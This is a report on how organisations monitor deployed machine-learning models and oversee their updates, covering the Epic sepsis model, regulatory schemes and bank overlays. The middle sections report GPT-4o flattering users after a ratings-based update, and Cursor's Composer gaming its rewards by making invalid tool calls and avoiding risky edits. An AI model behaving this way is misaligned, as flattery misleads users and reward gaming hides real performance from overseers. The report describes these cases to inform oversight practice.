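| Define | Choose what to measure, set thresholds | Mostly people, with some help from software |
| Observe | Collect inputs, predictions and logs | Software, once people have set it up |
| Detect | Run statistical tests and threshold checks | Mostly software |
| Notify | Send alerts, show dashboards | Software sends alerts; people consult dashboards |
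| Analyse | Find the cause and judge how serious it is | Mostly people |
| Respond | Block an output, retrain the model | Mostly software |

The last row is misleading. Naveed and colleagues write in their summary that response still depends heavily on people, but they class it as mostly automated in their detailed results. This is probably because they list only two kinds of response, blocking unacceptable outputs and automated retraining, both of which software does. The table omits work such as an engineer repairing a failed join by hand.

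Across the 94 sources in the review, feature drift is among the most commonly monitored properties and concept drift is the least common, with two sources. Software therefore reports that the inputs have changed, and people have to work out whether the model is now wrong. They find this hard, and locating the cause of a problem is the most common difficulty in the review (31 sources), just ahead of unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30).

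There is little evidence that the tools help. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Many of the 45 are vendors' websites. One vendor, Sentry, advertises that its customers resolve incidents 20–30% faster but provides no study to support the figure. The existing evaluations mostly measure detection and speed, and rarely measure whether staff made better decisions.

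The same researcher also led a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025). Of these practitioners, 77% monitored their systems: 47% with automated methods, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback and 2% with a mixture. The paper cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most deployed models had no monitoring. Both results can be right, because a practitioner who monitors one model may leave others unmonitored.

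Three quarters of those who monitored their models had encountered problems in operation, compared with about half of those who did not. Some of those without monitoring may have had problems they did not notice.

Finding and fixing a problem took 60% of participants two days or less, and the rest from three days to more than a week. These times are probably a poor guide to how long it takes to find and fix concept drift. Many of the problems were slow responses or overloaded servers, which people can notice immediately. A shop that learns which customers left only weeks later cannot discover a faulty churn model in two days. The sample was also unusual, since 35% of participants lived in Pakistan and two thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer.

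### On-call rotas and alert fatigue

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), by Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, reports interviews with 18 engineers who kept models running in fields such as banking, retail and self-driving cars. Six described on-call rotas in which one engineer takes responsibility for a model for a week or two, opens a ticket for every problem, and writes a report at the end of the shift. Tickets often arrived faster than the engineers could deal with them.

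Most alerts did not matter. One engineer estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, and could remember only one critical alert in years. Teams typically set an alert on every input and every prediction, which makes false alarms almost certain. Suppose a model has 100 inputs, and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on any day. If the alarms are independent, there will be at least one on about 63% of days, and an average of 14 over a two-week shift. If a real problem occurs every two months, the engineer will see about 60 false alarms for each real one. Ignoring most alerts is therefore a sensible use of time, but it risks missing the real problem.

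The engineers also lacked the knowledge to tell which alarms were real. One said that new colleagues dreaded their shifts because they did not know what to act on. The team responded by putting two people on each shift, one of them a learner who mostly asked questions. Elsewhere, engineers had written limits for each input and then left the company, and their successors could not keep the limits up to date. Expert Monitoring, which uses written scenarios, is one way to address this loss of knowledge.

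Many teams avoided the judgement by retraining often. One engineer whose model retrained every day said that the team had never had to deal with a stale model. Another team started a new training run whenever the last one finished, every three to four hours. None of the 18 engineers had a scientific method for choosing the interval. Frequent retraining works if outcomes arrive quickly. One engineer, who waited at least two weeks for outcomes, admitted having no idea how well the models were performing on live data.

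People had more influence before a release than after an alarm. Several companies introduced a new model in stages, starting with a trial in which customers never saw its predictions and then moving to a canary release. During one chatbot's slow release, a product manager who knew what customers should not read would message the engineers about odd replies, and they would add a filter, which they could do the same day.

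Alert fatigue persists. Participants in the 2025 survey also complained of it, although only a third answered the question about difficulties. In the 2026 review, 15 sources report trouble with alerts and thresholds and 19 offer techniques to address it, but Naveed and colleagues still list alert fatigue as an open problem.

### The sepsis model that a hospital switched off

The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100. The score is meant to be the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, within six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital used an alert threshold of 6.

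In April 2020, the hospital's clinical AI committee switched off the sepsis alerts, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This would be concept drift, since a fever that used to suggest sepsis now often meant COVID-19.

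In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee, recalls that the warning came from nurses, who described the number of alerts as unsustainable. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) supports their account. It compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case and found that daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

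Part of this rise occurred because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% (953/6,634). The rest must have come either from patients who were sicker than usual, whose alerts may have been right, or from the model mistaking COVID-19 for sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the claim that the alerts were spurious rests on the clinicians' judgement. The committee had good reason to act in either case, because even correct alerts are of little use to nurses who cannot keep up with them.

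Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts reached 15% in the third week and 21% in the fourth, so the Michigan committee acted about a week after the overall rise became clear. None of the accounts gives the date of the first complaint.

Nurses are much more likely to notice a false alert than to notice that an alert never came. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) summarises a study in which researchers found missed sepsis cases by examining 38,455 records from the same hospital, dating from 2018 and 2019. Of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, the model had missed 1,709, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. On these figures, only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

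### The ChatGPT update that some testers doubted

In Michigan, the people who saw the problem could report it to those who could act. OpenAI's testers could too, but they were overruled.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. A week later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

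The usual tests had looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they had not identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery. The company gave the favourable figures more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial resembled a canary release, but it could not have been an independent check. Because people approve of flattery, it would improve both the ratings used in training and the reactions measured in the trial. The testers were using a different standard, so their vague unease was more informative than another favourable number.

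By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, because this was the fastest remedy. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was complete four days after the release ended. OpenAI then promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the trial results were good.

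### A coding model with several versions a day

Cursor makes an editor in which an AI agent writes and changes computer programs. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), the company describes how it trains the model behind the agent, Composer, on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At that rate, a correction that took four days would span many versions. Software turns the reactions into rewards, which are scores that training is meant to increase, and adjusts the model. The new version then goes through a set of coding tests, and Cursor deploys it if they show no significant decline.

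Composer learned to avoid penalties in two ways that Cursor had to correct. The model works by calling tools, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any training case with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also began to put off risky changes by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor's monitoring showed a sharp fall in how often the model edited code, and Cursor changed the reward.

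Nobody can properly study a new version every five hours, so the engineers oversee updates mainly by choosing the rewards and tests and watching for odd trends. Both failures began with a choice of rewards or tests, and correcting them required someone who knew why a coding agent should sometimes risk making an edit.

| Case | Who noticed | Who could stop it | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|
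| Sepsis alerts | Nurses, from the number of alerts | The hospital's AI committee | Three to four weeks from the first COVID-19 patient |
| ChatGPT update | Some testers before release, many users after it | OpenAI's decision-makers | Four days from full release to full rollback |
| Composer | Engineers, from changes in the model's behaviour | Cursor's engineers | Not published |

The correction times are hard to compare because OpenAI could return to a version that had worked a few days earlier. The hospital had no sepsis model suited to COVID-19 patients, so it went without one.

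### When a person's presence changes little

A company can truthfully report that a person oversees its model even if that person has no effect. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" often serves to reassure the public without explaining what the human does. The paper distinguishes receiving information from having control. The nurses in Michigan had only information, but it reached a committee that had control. OpenAI's testers also had information, but the people with control overruled them.

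A model can produce so many alerts that people oversee it in name only. At one major health system, a clinician was nominally responsible for every alert from the Epic model, yet *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff acknowledged only 13% of them in 2023.

The time people have to check an alert also matters. The delivery-platform test by Hu and colleagues allowed one minute, which is enough for an engineer to read a chart but not to find out whether a rival has launched a campaign.

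A person may also have no information that the model lacks. The same article reports that the Epic model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but this fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model had largely learned to recognise the clinicians' own suspicions, so a doctor who agrees with such an alert is not providing an independent check.

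People overseeing a model can also defer to it too much. Finlayson and colleagues cite a case in which radiologists relied too much on software for reading mammograms and became worse at detecting cancer. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved decisions. The combination outperformed both the people and the AI when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

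This comparison is strict, because a doctor with software can do better than the doctor alone and still fall short of the software alone. The studies also concern single decisions made with an AI system's help, whereas someone who approves model updates makes fewer decisions and can take longer over each. *Humanwashing* is an argument without new data. It repeats the claim, from a 2022 paper by Ben Green on government algorithms, that no empirical evidence shows human oversight improving decisions. The Michigan committee does show that people can stop a system they no longer trust, although nobody measured whether patients were better off afterwards.

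### Sending people only selected cases

If people help most where they know more than the model, a system could send them only those cases. Suppose a shift brings 100 alerts, ten of which need action, and the engineer has time to investigate 20 properly. An engineer who chooses at random will find two of the ten on average. A filter that picks 20 alerts containing six real problems triples that number, but it leaves the other four among the 80 alerts that nobody reads.

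The best evidence for selection comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to one of two procedures. In the usual one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram, and only those with the highest risk went to a second radiologist. With the software, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual procedure. They also saw the software's scores, so better selection may not explain the whole gain. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, whereas some alerts are never read by anyone.

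*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The sepsis model's second version ranked patients by risk fairly well (scores of 0.82 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance), but most of its alerts were still false, and the researchers advise hospitals to silence some of them. Many hospitals let staff temporarily mute a patient's alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated this for the second version at one regional health system, and the model's score fell to 0.53. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early in their stay, and muting their alerts at that point also hides the later ones, when sepsis is close.

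So a filter should respond to new evidence about a case rather than mute alerts based on time alone. Learning from engineers' past behaviour has a similar weakness. One company in the interviews by Shankar and colleagues was building a tool to reduce noise by recording which alerts its engineers had ignored. If they had ignored some because they were tired, the tool would learn to hide alerts that deserved attention.

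A company can check its filter by reading a few of the rejected alerts. If the engineer in the example reads five of the other 80 alerts, picked at random, in every shift, about five real problems will turn up in 20 shifts, which is enough to estimate roughly how many real problems the filter misses.

Selection might also suit model updates, since a fallible expert is worth asking only when the answer could change the decision. But neither the screening trial nor the muting study involved a decision about updating a model, so the evidence for this use is indirect.

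### How often oversight succeeds

The three cases are public because somebody noticed a failure and the organisation wrote about it. A hospital whose nurses stopped reading the alerts without telling anyone would not have produced a paper. Alerts rose at most of the larger hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, but they mention a pause only at Michigan. The other hospitals' numbers would look the same whether staff coped with the alerts or ignored them.

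The ChatGPT case seems to suggest that a company should listen to its testers, but whether it should block every update they doubt depends on how often they doubt good ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 updates are harmful, and testers doubt 80% of the harmful ones and 30% of the rest. They would doubt 40 harmful updates and 285 good ones, so a company that blocked every update they doubted would hold back about seven good updates for each harmful one. That may be worthwhile for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but nobody can tell from the one update that went wrong.

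*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of mechanisms such as runtime checks, audit logs and approval steps. Many of the studies proposed a design or prototype, and fewer tested one in realistic production or over a long period. To measure how often its staff judge updates correctly, a company would have to record every doubt and approval before a release, including those for updates that turned out well, and compare them with the outcomes.

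## What do regulators require before a model is updated?

A shop can decide whether to keep such records, because no regulator approves changes to its churn model. Medical-device makers and banks have less freedom. In the United States, a device maker can agree with the regulator on the terms of later updates before the first sale. The EU AI Act allows a similar arrangement and also requires that people be able to overrule the system. Bank supervisors let experts change a model's output directly, but expect the bank to justify the change.

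### US plans for future changes to medical devices

A company normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if it changes an authorised medical device in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can be such a change.

Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed a company to include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make the changes described in it without applying again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) explains what a plan should contain. The current edition, from August 2025, also contains a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

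A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** each planned change, the reason for it, how often updates will happen, and whether software or a person will carry them out.
- **Modification protocol:** how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the results a new version must achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

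The FDA recommends that a company's plan for updating a model list only a few specific changes that the company can test. This guidance is not binding, so a company may propose another approach. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, departing from it generally makes the device illegal to sell.

### One retraining under a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and make it work with more X-ray machines.

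The original model finds 85% of misplaced tubes. The maker will retrain it after collecting 5,000 new X-rays, or earlier if a monitor detects drift. The maker will then test the new model on 400 X-rays with misplaced tubes, plus others with correctly placed ones. The developers have no access to these X-rays, which come from hospitals that supplied no training data. To pass, the new model must have a detection rate whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 85%, and a false-alarm rate no more than two percentage points above the original's.

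Suppose the new model finds 364 of the 400 misplaced tubes, or 91%. The interval is roughly 88% to 94%, so the model passes if its false-alarm rate is also acceptable. The maker then documents the change, updates the labelling, tells hospitals how performance has changed, and releases the model without a new application.

Now suppose the new model finds 352, or 88%. The interval starts just below 85%, so the maker has to record a failure and keep the old model, even though the new one is probably better. The maker may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as damaged image files. Without this rule, a maker could keep testing until the model passed by chance.

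The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original and the most recent one. The comparison with the original prevents small declines in performance from adding up. If the only limit were a false-alarm rate two percentage points above the previous version's, five updates could raise the rate by ten points without failing a test.

The table applies the FDA's examples to this device. The last row adapts a case about ventilator software.

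| Change | Does the maker need a new application? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on new X-rays and pass the planned tests | No |
| Add an X-ray machine using the planned tests | No |
| Also detect collapsed lungs in the same pictures | Yes, because the plan does not include this use |
| Retrain as planned, but change how experts establish the correct answers | Yes, because the maker did not follow the protocol |

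A plan can cover an event that nobody foresaw, because it describes updates rather than their causes. Suppose hospitals switch to a new tube that shows up only faintly on X-rays. Retraining the model on X-rays of the new tube would probably fall within the plan. But if radiologists could not see the tube well enough to label the X-rays, and the maker had to use CT scans instead, the maker would need a new application. In either case, the maker first has to collect and label enough images, so it cannot fix the model immediately.

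Experts therefore make most of their decisions before the device goes on sale, when they choose the permitted changes and the tests. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and suggests setting limits on such updates. It is less definite about rollback, asking in a list of questions whether the maker will have, "if applicable", criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version.

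Other countries may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) in August. It covers medical software in general and, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), assumes that planned changes will not alter what the software is for. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to finalise it in the 2027 fiscal year.

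### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI-based medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Before release, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

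Under Article 3, a change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

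This resembles the FDA's arrangement, but outside review can be much weaker. The provider of a credit-scoring model does the conformity assessment itself, so no regulator has to approve its planned changes beforehand. For many medical devices, an independent body takes part in the assessment.

Suppose a bank develops a credit model that retrains itself every three months. If the bank described this retraining in the original documentation, it does not need a new assessment each time. If a recession leads the bank to rebuild the model in a way it had not planned, it has to consider whether the new version still meets requirements such as accuracy. The bank would also need a new assessment if it started using the model for another purpose that changed the basis of the original assessment.

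### Oversight and monitoring under the AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unusual behaviour, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. As written, these rules give overseers both information and control, which were separate in several of the cases in the previous section.

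These rules cover the use of a system, not the approval of its updates. A bank could let software retrain its credit model as planned, as long as suitable people could oversee the model's use. However, a loan officer who overrules a mistaken rejection may not realise that the latest retraining caused the same mistake in hundreds of other cases.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan for it, but the European Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for the plan. It must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

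### When the AI Act's rules apply

The main rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
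| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the systems with the earlier new date, and the trade association Leaseurope gives both dates.

According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the postponement covers the definition of a high-risk system, the design requirements, and the duties of providers and users. Articles 43 and 72 are in other parts of the Act, so they formally began to apply in August 2026. They probably have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems also apply.

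An update can also bring an older system under the Act. The Act's transitional rules generally exempt high-risk systems already on the market when the main requirements begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider might therefore put off a useful redesign to avoid the new duties.

### Why bank supervisors accept overlays

Banks set aside money, called provisions, for loans they expect borrowers not to repay. Under IFRS 9, the accounting standard used by banks in the EU, they must consider information about the future as well as past losses. An overlay is an adjustment that experts make after a model calculates the expected losses. Like a planner's manual change to a sales forecast, it corrects the output but leaves the model unchanged.

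The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, asked 51 of them in 2022 and again in 2023 how they allowed for new risks such as energy shortages, inflation and geopolitical conflict. It published the results in *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024). Depending on the risk, 53% to 76% of the banks used overlays to allow for it. Overlays made up roughly a quarter of the provisions for loans that borrowers were still repaying normally, and this share was not falling.

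The ECB considers overlays the best available method when there is too little history to build a reliable model. Adding a new risk to a model without enough data makes the model worse, and banks that ignore the risk underestimate losses. In the second review, between 12% and 21% of the banks relied mainly on older models driven by broad economic figures such as GDP. The ECB objects to this because a trade war might bankrupt exporters without reducing GDP. *Overlays and in-model adjustments* (McCaul and Walter, 2023) made the same criticism after the first review.

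Supervisors thus allow experts to act on an event before any labels exist. The FDA's procedure does not allow this, because a retrained model must first pass a test on labelled cases.

### What supervisors object to

The ECB found that a third of the banks relied too heavily on purely subjective judgement or lacked a sound process for using information. Some added one "umbrella" overlay for many different risks, which nobody can check properly because it does not show which event should cause which losses. In 44% of the banks, responsibilities were unclear and the finance and business departments had little or no part in the process, so the people most likely to know about an event might have had no say in the overlay.

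Many banks also added an overlay to the total without reconsidering which loans had become riskier. Under IFRS 9, a bank provides for the next 12 months' expected losses on an ordinary loan, but for expected losses over the loan's whole life once its risk has increased significantly. Suppose a new tariff doubles expected losses on loans to exporters, from €5 million to €10 million over the next year and from €20 million to €40 million over the loans' whole life. A bank that only adds an overlay for the coming year sets aside €10 million, while one that also reclassifies all the loans sets aside €40 million. In the second review, 49% of the banks let overlays or similar adjustments at least partly affect how they classified loans, up from 43% a year earlier.

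Overlays may also reflect what a bank can afford. The ECB found that banks with higher profits before provisions had larger overlays relative to their loans, whereas provisions calculated by models showed no such relationship. It interpreted this as a sign that banks were using overlays to manage reported earnings. The result is suggestive, but banks that charge high interest on risky loans could have both higher profits and a real need for larger overlays, which the models would miss if it came from new risks. Comparing overlays with later losses would help distinguish the two explanations.

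The ECB does not require overlays to be temporary. It finds their continued use plausible because new risks keep appearing, and it expects some of these risks to affect banks for a long time. The consultancy d-fine reports in *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026) that some European banks still have adjustments at 50–60% of their pandemic peak. This figure does not show whether a bank has kept an old overlay or replaced it with one for a new risk. Rabobank's overlay for geopolitical risk, for example, rose from €76 million to €128 million during 2025, according to Zanders, another consultancy.

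If a bank keeps an overlay after retraining its model on loans from the event, it counts the extra losses twice, because the model's own figure already includes them. A permanent overlay can also hide a fault in the model that the bank should have fixed.

UK guidance addresses this second problem more directly. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published its *Model risk management principles for banks* in 2023. The principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. These banks should document adjustments to model outputs, report results with and without them, and have the adjustments reviewed independently. Reviewers should ask whether an adjustment is still relevant and whether a fault in the model made it necessary. The Bank of England and the European Banking Authority shared the ECB's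 concern about overlays, and both raised it within a few weeks in late 2023, according to *European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays*.

### Weaker guidance for US banks

In April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It lists overlays as one possible response when a model no longer performs as expected, along with adjusting or rebuilding the model.

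The regulators recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. OpenAI's testers had expertise, but not enough influence to stop the ChatGPT update. When a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the regulators also recommend checking that judgement by comparing the model's results with what later happened.

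The guidance is not enforceable. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They describe documentation as helpful but do not specify what a bank must record about an overlay. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them.

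### How the arrangements compare

| | FDA change plan | EU AI Act | Bank overlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| When experts decide | Mostly before the device goes on sale | Before release for planned changes; during use for individual outputs | When the bank calculates its provisions, usually for whole groups of loans |
| What the organisation records | The plan, test results, failures and changes made | Planned changes, system logs and performance data | Under ECB and UK expectations, the reason, method and review |
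| Response to an unforeseen event | Retrain if the plan allows it; otherwise apply again | Overrule or stop the system; reassess it after a substantial unplanned change | Add an overlay immediately |

An overlay is the fastest way to use an expert's knowledge of an event, but it is the hardest to test. The FDA's plan requires the strongest test, so it takes the longest. The EU's rules let a person stop a harmful system immediately, as the Michigan hospital did with its sepsis alerts, but this does not produce a better system.

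A bank could combine the two approaches by adding an overlay while it waits for losses to appear in its data, then retraining the model according to a plan agreed in advance. The plan would have to state when the overlay ends, so that the bank does not count the event twice.

### Evidence that the rules work

The FDA's scenarios show how its procedure should work, but they are all hypothetical. To find out whether change plans benefit patients, researchers would have to compare devices updated under a plan with similar devices whose makers applied for permission each time. Faster updates could help patients by correcting errors sooner, or harm them if the planned tests missed a problem. The EU's main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so there is no experience with them.

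The ECB's repeated review provides some evidence that supervision changes what banks do. Between the two rounds, the share of banks that made provisions for climate and environmental risks rose from 16% to 55%, and many of these banks had received individual recommendations in that time. However, the review had no comparison group of unsupervised banks, and some banks might have changed their methods anyway. In the second round, the ECB rated the governance of only 30 banks as satisfactory.

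The review also does not show whether better procedures led to more accurate provisions. Banks with weaker practices set aside less money relative to their loans. The ECB takes this as a sign that they were underprepared, but their provisions were too low only if later losses exceeded them.

Banks could calculate the forecast value added by their overlays, as companies do for planners' adjustments. Supervisors would need these figures from several different events, because results from 51 banks hit by the same recession are not independent tests of expert judgement.
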